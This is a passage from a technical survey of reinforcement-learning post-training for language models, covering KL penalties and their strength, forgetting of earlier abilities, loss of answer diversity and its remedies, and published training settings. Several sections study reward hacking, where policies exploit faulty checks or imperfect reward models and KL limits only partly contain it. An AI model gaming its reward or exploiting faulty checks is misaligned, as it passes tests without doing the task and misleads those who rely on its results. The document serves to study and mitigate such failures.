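The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the sampling engine keeps generating rollouts while the policy changes, so the rollouts are out of date. None of the four combinations gives an exact gradient in this setting. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with β = 0.005 and three levels of delay. Training became unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it. Runs on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Evidently, a penalty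 can help when rollouts are out of date even where it slows training on fresh ones.

### Choosing β and the reference model

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, gaining a full point of reward offsets the penalty for a divergence of up to 20. That limit averages 0.02 per token for a response of 1,000 tokens, but 0.2 per token for one of 100.

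Too large a β prevents useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of models that exploit automatic checks, reports that raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in one experiment. Training had been suppressing the exploits, and the penalty undid that improvement.

A developer can also replace the reference model with the current policy every few hundred updates. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the original reference. If training reached its target between replacements, every round would multiply the odds of success by e^(1/β). In the four-response example with β = 1, the pass rate would rise from 35% to 59%, then 80%, then 92%.

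In theory, two such rounds have the same target as one round with half the β, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that using a smaller β from the start did not work as a substitute. The result evidently depends on the course of training as well as the target, perhaps because a weak penalty allows large early changes that later updates do not reverse.

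Several developers have dropped the penalty. The same paper lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among large models trained without it, and Kimi K2 among those that kept it. Removing the penalty saves the memory needed for a reference model and lets the policy explore more freely. Removing it is also less risky when the reward comes from an automatic check than when it comes from a learned reward model. In the paper's experiments on human preferences and mathematics, gradient regularisation did better than either using a KL penalty or using no penalty. This method favours policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly.

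### An entropy bonus instead of a reference

Rewarding the policy's entropy also saves memory. It replaces the penalty with a bonus of −α log π_θ(y|x), which, as in preference matching, amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tested this bonus on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers divided the bonus by the response's length so that the policy could not increase it by writing longer responses.

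At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL penalty kept training stable, but every model with the entropy bonus soon began to exploit the reward model. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the smallest and largest of these models stable. The smallest did about as well without the bonus, so its stability did not depend on it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

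The entropy bonus does not push the policy back toward normal text. If a response becomes very improbable under both the policy and the reference model, the KL penalty may stay small while the entropy bonus keeps growing, so strings that no one would write can earn a large bonus. When the researchers penalised entropy instead, the smallest model stayed stable at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not improve. They ran each configuration once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

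### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the danger in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score under reinforcement learning followed

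d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. A KL penalty did not measurably raise the true score at a given divergence, so it acted much like stopping early. In 2024 a team led by Rafailov found similar curves for DPO and related methods, sometimes with the peak before the end of the first pass through the data.

The safe distance also varies between models. In the Pythia experiments, the 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed at divergences where the 1-billion-parameter model did not, so a KL limit that works for one model may not work for another.

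Limiting the divergence from the reference model protects only partially against reward hacking. Suppose the reference model exploits a faulty check in one response out of 1,000. A policy whose divergence is 0.1 can exploit it in almost 4% of its responses, and one whose divergence is 1 can do so in 22%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that the penalty implies little reward hacking only if the reference model rarely hacks and the divergence is small.

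The penalty also doesn't distinguish honest successes from exploits. Suppose response C in the four-response example passes the check by cheating. C makes up 29% of the accepted responses under the reference model, and it keeps that share under the tilted target for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* therefore concludes that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

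The protection can fail altogether if very large errors in the reward are not rare enough, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's responses scores at least 100 by mistake, and one in a trillion scores at least 10,000, though these responses are no better than the rest. The table shows policies that give a small share of their probability to these responses and otherwise copy the reference model. The last column assumes instead that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

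| Frequency in the reference model | Share in the policy | KL divergence | Reward gained, heavy tail | Reward gained, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | at least 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | at least 10 | 0.007 |

When the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain more reward at a smaller divergence without producing better answers. It can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence, so no value of β prevents this. The average of exp(r/β) is infinite, so the tilted target's normalizing constant Z(x) does not exist. With normal errors, the gain shrinks along with the divergence.

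Real models have limited response lengths, so Z(x) is always finite. The policy would also have to find the extreme errors before it could exploit them. Kwa and colleagues examined existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, rules out this failure, but the policy can still exploit a faulty check.

A penalty that grows faster than a logarithm addresses the weakness. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π_θ/π_ref over the policy's samples, minus one. It is about 100 for the first policy in the table and about a million for the second, so the second no longer looks closer to the reference model. By a standard inequality, the gain in average reward is also at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

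In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues built this idea into a preference-training method called χPO. DPO's implicit reward uses the logarithm of the ratio π_θ/π_ref, and χPO adds the ratio itself. For an answer that has become 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6 and the sum is 104.6, so the policy needs much smaller changes in probability to fit the same preference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that this protects against over-optimisation when the data cover the answers of a good policy, even if the data cover little else. The practical evidence is weaker, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results.

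### Forgetting earlier abilities

Reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities even without any penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened the old ones. GRPO with no KL penalty reached similar scores on the new task and left the other abilities almost unchanged.

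Researchers found that forgetting depended on KL(π_ref, π_θ), measured only on prompts from the new task. To test this, they trained a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and measured how well it still recognised clothes. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For language models, the divergence explained 71%. Staying close to the original model mattered more than the training method, since in the digit task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

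Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under idealised conditions, that training on a pass-or-fail reward leads to the always-passing policy closest to the starting model. They model training as discarding failed samples and refitting the policy to the rest. Ordinary gradient steps do not follow this procedure exactly. In the four-response example, REINFORCE raises B's logit faster than C's from the first step, so the policy drifts from the proportions that would keep it closest to the starting model.

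Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and tested the penalty separately. GRPO caused about as little forgetting with β = 0 as with β = 0.05, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, where a negative loss is an improvement.

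| Trained task | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the policy's own samples. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated the training answers with the current model at the start of each pass. But they report that the link between forgetting and divergence from the starting model did not always hold in their experiments.

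Luo, Wang and colleagues replied directly in July 2026 with *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, arguing that earlier tests used tasks that were too old or too similar. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
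|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it caused a lot. The KL penalty helped this model, but across three model sizes it slowed learning without consistently raising the final score. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the prompts used to compute the penalty. The usual penalty compares the policy with the reference model on prompts from the current task, and the policy can stay close to the reference on those prompts while its answers to older ones change.

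The paper that introduces CPO proves that the drop in reward on an old task is at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length and D the average divergence per token on that task. This bound is loose, since it still allows a drop of 22 percentage points when B = 1, H = 1,000 and D = 0.0001. CPO itself needs no prompts from old tasks. It records which weights moved most during those tasks and penalises further changes to them.

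Other remedies supply the missing inputs. *CFA* (2026) stores the reference model's outputs on a fixed set of anchor inputs and penalises the policy for departing from those outputs. Lambert describes an older approach, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, that adds the pretraining loss on general text to the objective.

A fixed reference also cannot protect abilities the policy acquires during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that models often learn to solve a problem and later lose the ability, even when the training problems stay the same. They measured how far the success rate on each problem at the end of training fell below its best at any checkpoint. The average drop was 17.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on mathematics with GRPO and no penalty.

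Their remedy stores successful responses and adds a small supervised loss on them to each update. This cut the gap to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. In a separate test on mathematics, training without a penalty collapsed at high learning rates. A KL penalty did not reliably prevent this, but replaying past successes did. Shen and colleagues found the penalty more useful in programming, where the starting model, given enough attempts, could already solve most of the problems it would ever solve.

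## Loss of diversity and its remedies

Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, even when each answer is good. Researchers call this diversity collapse. It is a problem for users who want several ideas, and for proof search, where a program makes hundreds of attempts and keeps any that works. It is also a problem during training, because the policy can learn only from answers it samples.

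### Measuring diversity

Entropy needs nothing but the model's own probabilities, but it mixes variety among correct answers with uncertainty about being correct at all. Huang and colleagues separate the two. If the policy passes a check with probability ρ, then

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) H(π⁻)

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the policy's distributions over correct and incorrect answers, and h(ρ) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail outcome. In the four-response example, moving from the reference model to the filtered target lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.60, although B and C keep their proportions and H(π⁺) does not change. In Huang and colleagues' runs, H(π⁻) was usually several times as large as H(π⁺), so a rise in accuracy was enough to lower the total entropy.

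Other measures compare finished answers. They include the number of distinct word sequences, how much the answers differ in meaning, and the number of functionally different groups the answers fall into. If all the valid answers are known, another measure is the share of them that the model produces.

Work on reasoning mostly uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Given n sampled answers to a problem, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

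pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 256, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@16 is 12%. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time and another always solves the same half of the problems. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@16 of nearly 100% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k therefore measures how many problems are within a model's reach. A model that always gives the same correct proof still gets full marks.

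### Where the losses occur

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and Instruct in DPO. Reinforcement learning then made Think's answers more varied on most tasks, but on school mathematics it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level. A third model, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity across tasks. Reinforcement learning is therefore not always the main cause of lost diversity.

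Training with GRPO can put some problems out of a model's reach. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The trained model solved far more problems than the starting model when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting model solved more when each had 16. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy after training, while others that the starting model could sometimes solve went unsolved in 256 attempts. On one problem that the team examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

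### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for little variety in the first place. Dividing the tilted target's probabilities for two answers cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm gives

log(p*(y₁|x)/p*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

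Suppose the reference model gives two essays the same probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the higher-scoring essay e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as probable. Learned reward models rarely give two answers the same score, so with a small β this target puts almost all its probability on one answer. An entropy bonus with an equally small coefficient has the same effect.

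If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and only the reference ratio remains, as for B and C. A rare answer overtakes a common one only if its reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's reference probability to the rare one's. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two groups of good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, the other with a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy favors the second group once β falls below 0.25/1.90 = 0.13, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

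However, a narrow target cannot explain the Lean results. With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted target keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and passes at least as often as the reference model on every prompt. A policy that matched this target would therefore have a pass@k at least as high as the reference model's for every k.

Penalising the forward KL, KL(π_ref, π_θ), instead of the reverse KL leads to a different target:

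p(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This target is much less extreme. If the two essays were the only possible answers, the better one would be about 200 times as probable as the other at β = 0.001. But this target also gives wrong answers more probability. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, they get 6%, compared with less than 0.01% under the tilted target. Responses with equal rewards again keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model.

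GRPO implementations that put the K3 estimator in the loss may be using this penalty by accident. The penalty does not make training mode-covering, because the gradient of the whole objective is not the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target, as GX-Chen and colleagues prove.

### The direction of the divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to fitting the model by minimizing reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. As β shrinks, the reward term increasingly dominates the gradient of this objective.

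GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook account of mode-seeking assumes a policy too simple to match its target. A single Gaussian fitted to a target with two peaks covers one peak under the reverse KL and spreads over both under the forward KL. When they fitted a distribution with a separate logit for each outcome, minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks. Dymetman also links the collapse to policies that cannot represent the target.

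A language model falls between these cases. It can easily represent two answers to one prompt, but it shares its weights among thousands of prompts, and its training stops before it reaches the optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence could matter because it changes the best reachable policy, or only because it changes the path of training. They suggest, but have not tested, starting near the forward KL and moving gradually towards the reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near the reverse KL throughout, the path would matter.

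### Noise and feedback

Huang and colleagues propose a cause of diversity loss that requires neither a narrow target nor a weak network. When a model trains repeatedly on its own samples and every sample has a reward of 1, the updates average zero but still move the weights at random, as they do when a student imitates a teacher it already matches. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, a random step might change the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, or to the reverse. The average probability of each answer is still 0.5, but the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. These losses add up over many steps, an effect the team calls variance accumulation.

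Their theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the weights along every possible update. For a policy with two answers and one logit each, this holds only while the more common answer's probability is below about 82%. The theorem is therefore better at explaining how a balanced policy becomes lopsided than at explaining the last stage of a collapse.

The experiments support the idea that noise contributes to the loss of entropy. Huang and colleagues gave every sample a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of common answers most often and so raises entropy in most steps. As they predicted, entropy still fell over the long run, through rare but large drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, baselines that reduce the noise also slowed the loss of entropy.

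In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. Diversity kept falling after the policy reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. Sampling noise is probably the cause, because at that stage every sample earns the same reward and the average update is zero. A KL penalty preserved diversity but sometimes lowered accuracy.

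Before that stage, a systematic effect also operates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a policy with one logit per outcome, the exact gradient of the average reward gives

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is the advantage. This is the feedback that makes REINFORCE favour B over C, because the policy samples B more often. C starts with 29% of the correct answers. Following this gradient without any noise, its share is down to 7% when the policy passes 95% of the time and to 3% at 99%.

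A KL penalty changes the objective, and the exact gradient then leads to the tilted target. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable and suggest that the penalty only delays it. But with a small β, the pull towards that target is weak.

### The task of answering 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. They trained with several values of β and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

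The most likely explanation for runs settling on one answer is feedback and noise acting against a very weak penalty. If the target gives 1 at least half of the probability, always answering 1 lowers the penalised reward by at most β log 2. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0007 points, compared with a full point for a wrongly formatted answer. Feedback explains why most runs settled on the initially favoured answer, and noise could explain the exceptions. Repeating the runs with much larger batches would help separate the two, because only the noise would shrink. The target does not explain the result, because equal rewards leave both answers in their reference proportions. Nor does a lack of capacity, since the same network often learned to give both answers about equally under a different reward.

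### Mode-anchored rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. The program sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as its anchor z the good answer in the batch with the highest reference probability. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(x, z) + β log(π_ref(z|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and the other rewards stay the same. In the formula for the tilted target, the bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers become equally probable. In the four-response example with β = 1, C's reward rises from 1 to 1.92. The target becomes 0.30 for A, 0.34 each for B and C, and 0.02 for D.

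On the 1-or-2 task, MARA kept both answers in many runs and matched ordinary training in correctness. The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, treating the highest-scoring answers in each batch as good. The table shows the results, including scores from a second reward model on answers to separate test prompts. The last two columns measure how much the answers differ in meaning and how many are functionally different.

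| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Difference in meaning | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than RLOO on the training reward but higher on the second reward model. Only the forward-KL version showed a convincing gain in the number of different answers, which had a standard error of about 0.25. Neither version's answers differed in meaning as much as the starting model's. In drug design, MARA found 4–12% more high-reward molecules than the standard method, with similar structural variety.

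The method is risky when the reward is imperfect, because it weakens the pull towards the reference model for every answer above the threshold, including an exploit that the reference model would almost never write. It also evens out the probabilities of exact texts, so an idea that can be worded in many ways still gets more total probability than one with few wordings.

### Between forward and reverse KL

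Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered target and change the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, multiplies each sample's gradient by

min((p(y|x)/π_θ(y|x))^(1−α) − 1, 10)

minus the average of this quantity over the other samples for the prompt. At α = 0 this is the forward-KL weight of DPG with a cap, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL. Consider a correct answer whose target probability is ten times its current one. Its weight before the baseline is 9 at α = 0, 2.2 at α = 0.5 and 0.002 at α = 0.999. A wrong answer gets −1 in each case. Near α = 1, all correct answers therefore count almost equally, as in REINFORCE.

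The team used about 10,000 Lean problems that were known to be solvable and held back 200 for testing. They trained for 200 steps of 512 proofs each and sampled 256 proofs per test problem. With α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods. Its pass@1 was higher than the starting model's but lower than GRPO's. With α at 0.995 or above, the model matched the reinforcement learning methods at pass@1 and typically solved more problems in 256 attempts.

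At α = 0.25, only three problems that the starting model could solve became unsolvable. GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) was similarly conservative, so a developer can get part of the benefit without a new algorithm. Without the cap, training was unstable when α was about 0.5 or less. All the evidence comes from one model and one task.

### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) adds a matching term to GRPO's loss. The term is the mean squared difference between two sets of shares computed over each group of responses. In one set, each response's share is proportional to exp(r/T), where r is its reward and T is a temperature. In the other, it is proportional to the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token. The term favours equal average log-probabilities for responses with equal rewards.

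They tested it on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through several cities, where a solution can be valid but poor. They scored each solution against one from a conventional solver and counted invalid solutions as zero. The score rose from 40.1% under GRPO to 43.9% on problems in text form, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems shown as images. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 42.5% to 44.5%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, about the same as GRPO.

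It is less clear that the gains come from diversity. Li and colleagues measured the quality of solutions, not their variety, and their policy had lower entropy than GRPO's. One reason for the lower entropy may be that the method averages log-probabilities over tokens. With T = 1, a reward gap of one point requires a gap of 1 in average log-probability per token, which makes the better of two 400-token responses e⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁴, times as probable. Li and colleagues' claim that the policy would sample in proportion to exp(r/T) is therefore wrong for whole responses.

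### Dividing by frequency

Sinha and colleagues counter the feedback directly with inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. They then run GRPO as usual. Suppose a group of eight answers contains six 1s and two 2s, all correct and each with a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for each 1 and 4 for each 2, with an average of 2. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each 1 has an advantage of −0.67 and each 2 has an advantage of 2, so the update favours the rarer answer.

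The average update is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The scaled reward is the DPG weight, with the reward as the unnormalised score and final outcomes in place of whole responses. In the four-response example, B and C would each get a probability of 0.5.

The main test used HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid solutions, all of them known. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model found, averaged over five seeds.

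| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are the largest gains in diversity of any remedy here, but the measure ignores wrong answers, so it would not detect a loss of accuracy. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% with the group size and a lower limit on the estimated frequencies, and the table reports the best combination.

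Its molecule results are hard to interpret. In one drug-design task, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 molecules above the reward threshold, while the standard method found only one. GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same standard method on a task with the same name and threshold and found more than 5,000, so the set-ups must differ considerably.

Inverse probability scaling works only if a program can recognise when two outcomes are the same. If every essay in a group is unique, each has the same frequency and the scaling changes nothing. Comparing only the final answers to a mathematics problem would not help either, because all the correct solutions have the same answer.

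### Penalising only changes among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty discourages any move away from the reference model, even from wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues' conditional KL penalises only KL(π_θ⁺, π_ref⁺), the divergence between the two models' distributions over correct answers. The filtered target has a pass rate of 1 and a conditional KL of zero, so in principle it is the best policy for every positive β, and accuracy no longer conflicts with the penalty.

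The program estimates the penalty by computing log(π_θ/π_ref) for each correct response in a group and subtracting the average over the correct ones. Wrong responses get no penalty. Suppose training has raised the probability of correct response B from 0.25 to 0.90 and lowered that of correct response C from 0.10 to 0.04, so the log-ratios are 1.28 and −0.92. If the group contains one B and one C, the centred values are 1.10 and −1.10, and the penalty lowers the probability of B and raises that of C. If both had become twice as probable, the centred values would be zero.

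In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO. A conditional penalty with coefficient 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with coefficient 0.3, and reached higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the data, the model trained without a penalty was more accurate on tests similar to the training problems but collapsed on the hardest competition problems. The conditional penalty did better than the ordinary one across the tests. It still has a drawback in practice. Because the model's weights are shared, penalizing correct answers also affects incorrect ones.

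Each configuration ran with a single seed. The estimate also requires at least two correct responses in a group. In the shorter runs, which used four samples per prompt, a problem with a 10% pass rate would meet that condition only about 5% of the time, so the penalty rarely preserves diversity on the problems the model is least likely to solve.

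## Running the training stably

Training with a sound loss can still fail because of a bad learning rate, unsuitable prompts or outdated rollouts. Developers make these choices in a fairly fixed order, because each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, gives the settings for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

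### Training on preference pairs

The first decision is how to train the supervised starting point. The Olmo 3 team trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, with two passes over the demonstrations at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team averaged the weights from two runs with different learning rates.

The two answers in each preference pair need to differ clearly in quality. The team took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Further supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered the 7B model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because it had already learned from better demonstrations. DPO on the same preferred answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9.

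For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the team first used newer models to write answers and a better judge to rank them. This did no better than the previous generation's data (55.4 against 55.5), apparently because nearly all the answers were good. Including answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst one raised the score to 57.4. Adding the pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models raised it to 60.4.

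Preferred answers also tend to be longer, and the model learns to imitate their length. The team therefore kept chat pairs only if the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but reinforcement learning that started from the resulting model was steadier and ended with better results.

The learning rate for DPO is much lower than for supervised training. Olmo 3 Think used 8 × 10⁻⁸ at 7 billion parameters, about 600 times lower than in its supervised stage, while Olmo 3 Instruct used 10⁻⁶. These values do not carry over reliably between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than those in an established recipe for Llama 3.1.

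Training for too long is also harmful. Scores on everyday instructions and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. The Olmo 3 team therefore trained for one pass over the data, tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and chose among the checkpoints by comparing benchmark scores and reading answers. The first *OLMo* (2024) model was trained for three passes.

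During the run, developers should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, because the DPO loss can improve while both fall. This also happens in successful runs, so if the preferred answers' log-probability falls, developers should sample answers to held-out prompts before deciding whether to stop. If the sampled answers have become repetitive, or the model has started complying with harmful requests, developers should return to an earlier checkpoint and remove pairs whose answers are too similar.

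### Training on the model's own samples

On-policy training can start from the supervised model or from the DPO model. In a test with Olmo 3 Think, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the supervised model's average score from 70.1 to 71.9 and the DPO model's from 72.7 to 74.1. These scores come from one evaluation each. The DPO model had lower entropy but solved more competition problems when given up to 32 attempts, so a model with low entropy can still be a good starting point.

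The prompts must be neither too easy nor too hard, because a group of responses that all get the same reward contributes no gradient. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group are correct in 43% of cases. At a pass rate of 99% or 1%, all eight get the same reward 92% of the time. For its 7B model, Olmo 3 sampled eight responses per prompt in advance and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. It also halved the share of some subtasks on which the model did especially badly. For the 32B model, it instead kept sampling during training until it had a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. Without this refilling, fewer groups in each batch contribute a gradient as the model improves.

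In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) dropped groups in which every response received the same reward, without replacing them. They also permanently removed any prompt whose pass rate had reached 90%. Both changes raised the score that training eventually reached. They call their complete recipe ScaleRL.

A batch that is too small gives noisy gradients, and a group that is too small rarely contains both successes and failures. Khatri and colleagues found that how they split a batch between prompts and responses mattered little when the total stayed the same. In a smaller test, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict its own behaviour. The model scored 0.70 with groups of 16, 0.68 with groups of 8 and 0.62 with groups of 4.

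The learning rate had a larger effect in that test. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.48, about the level of guessing. Replacing a graded reward with a pass-or-fail one lowered the score to 0.57. How the reward is rescaled seems to matter less than how much information it contains. Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, divided them by the whole batch's, or left them undivided.

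DeepSeek makes several updates per batch, so all but the first are off-policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a filter to keep these updates stable. It drops a response if its advantage is negative and its average log-probability per token has fallen by more than a set limit since sampling. Such a response is already much less probable, and lowering its probability further could destabilise training.

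DeepSeek also samples with a cut-off that excludes improbable tokens, and excludes the same tokens when it computes the new probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the cut-off removes the third. The sampling probability of the first token is then 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63. If the training engine still used 0.60, the ratio would start at 0.95 instead of 1.

The last choice before starting is how far sampling may lag behind training. Waiting for every response to finish leaves hardware idle, because responses differ greatly in length. The engine that trained Olmo 3 still spent 75% of its time waiting for data. Letting the sampling engine load new weights in the middle of a response raised its speed from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second. Khatri and colleagues found that limiting the lag to four or eight updates worked equally well.

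Developers can allow a longer delay if they reuse each batch less. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, made three passes over each batch in its main runs. For a version of the model that reasons at length, it allowed a delay of up to four updates but made only one pass.

The table shows published settings. A dash means that the setting does not apply or the report does not give it.

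| Setting | *Olmo 3*, 7B Think, DPO | *Olmo 3*, 32B Think, RL | JustRL, 1.5B | ScaleRL, 8B | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | supervised | DPO | distilled | supervised | distilled from specialists |
| Prompt filtering | – | mixed rewards only, batch refilled | none | mixed rewards only, pass rate below 90% | – |
| Batch | 128 pairs | 128 prompts × 8 | 256 prompts × 8 | 48 prompts × 16 | – |
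| Learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸, decaying | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
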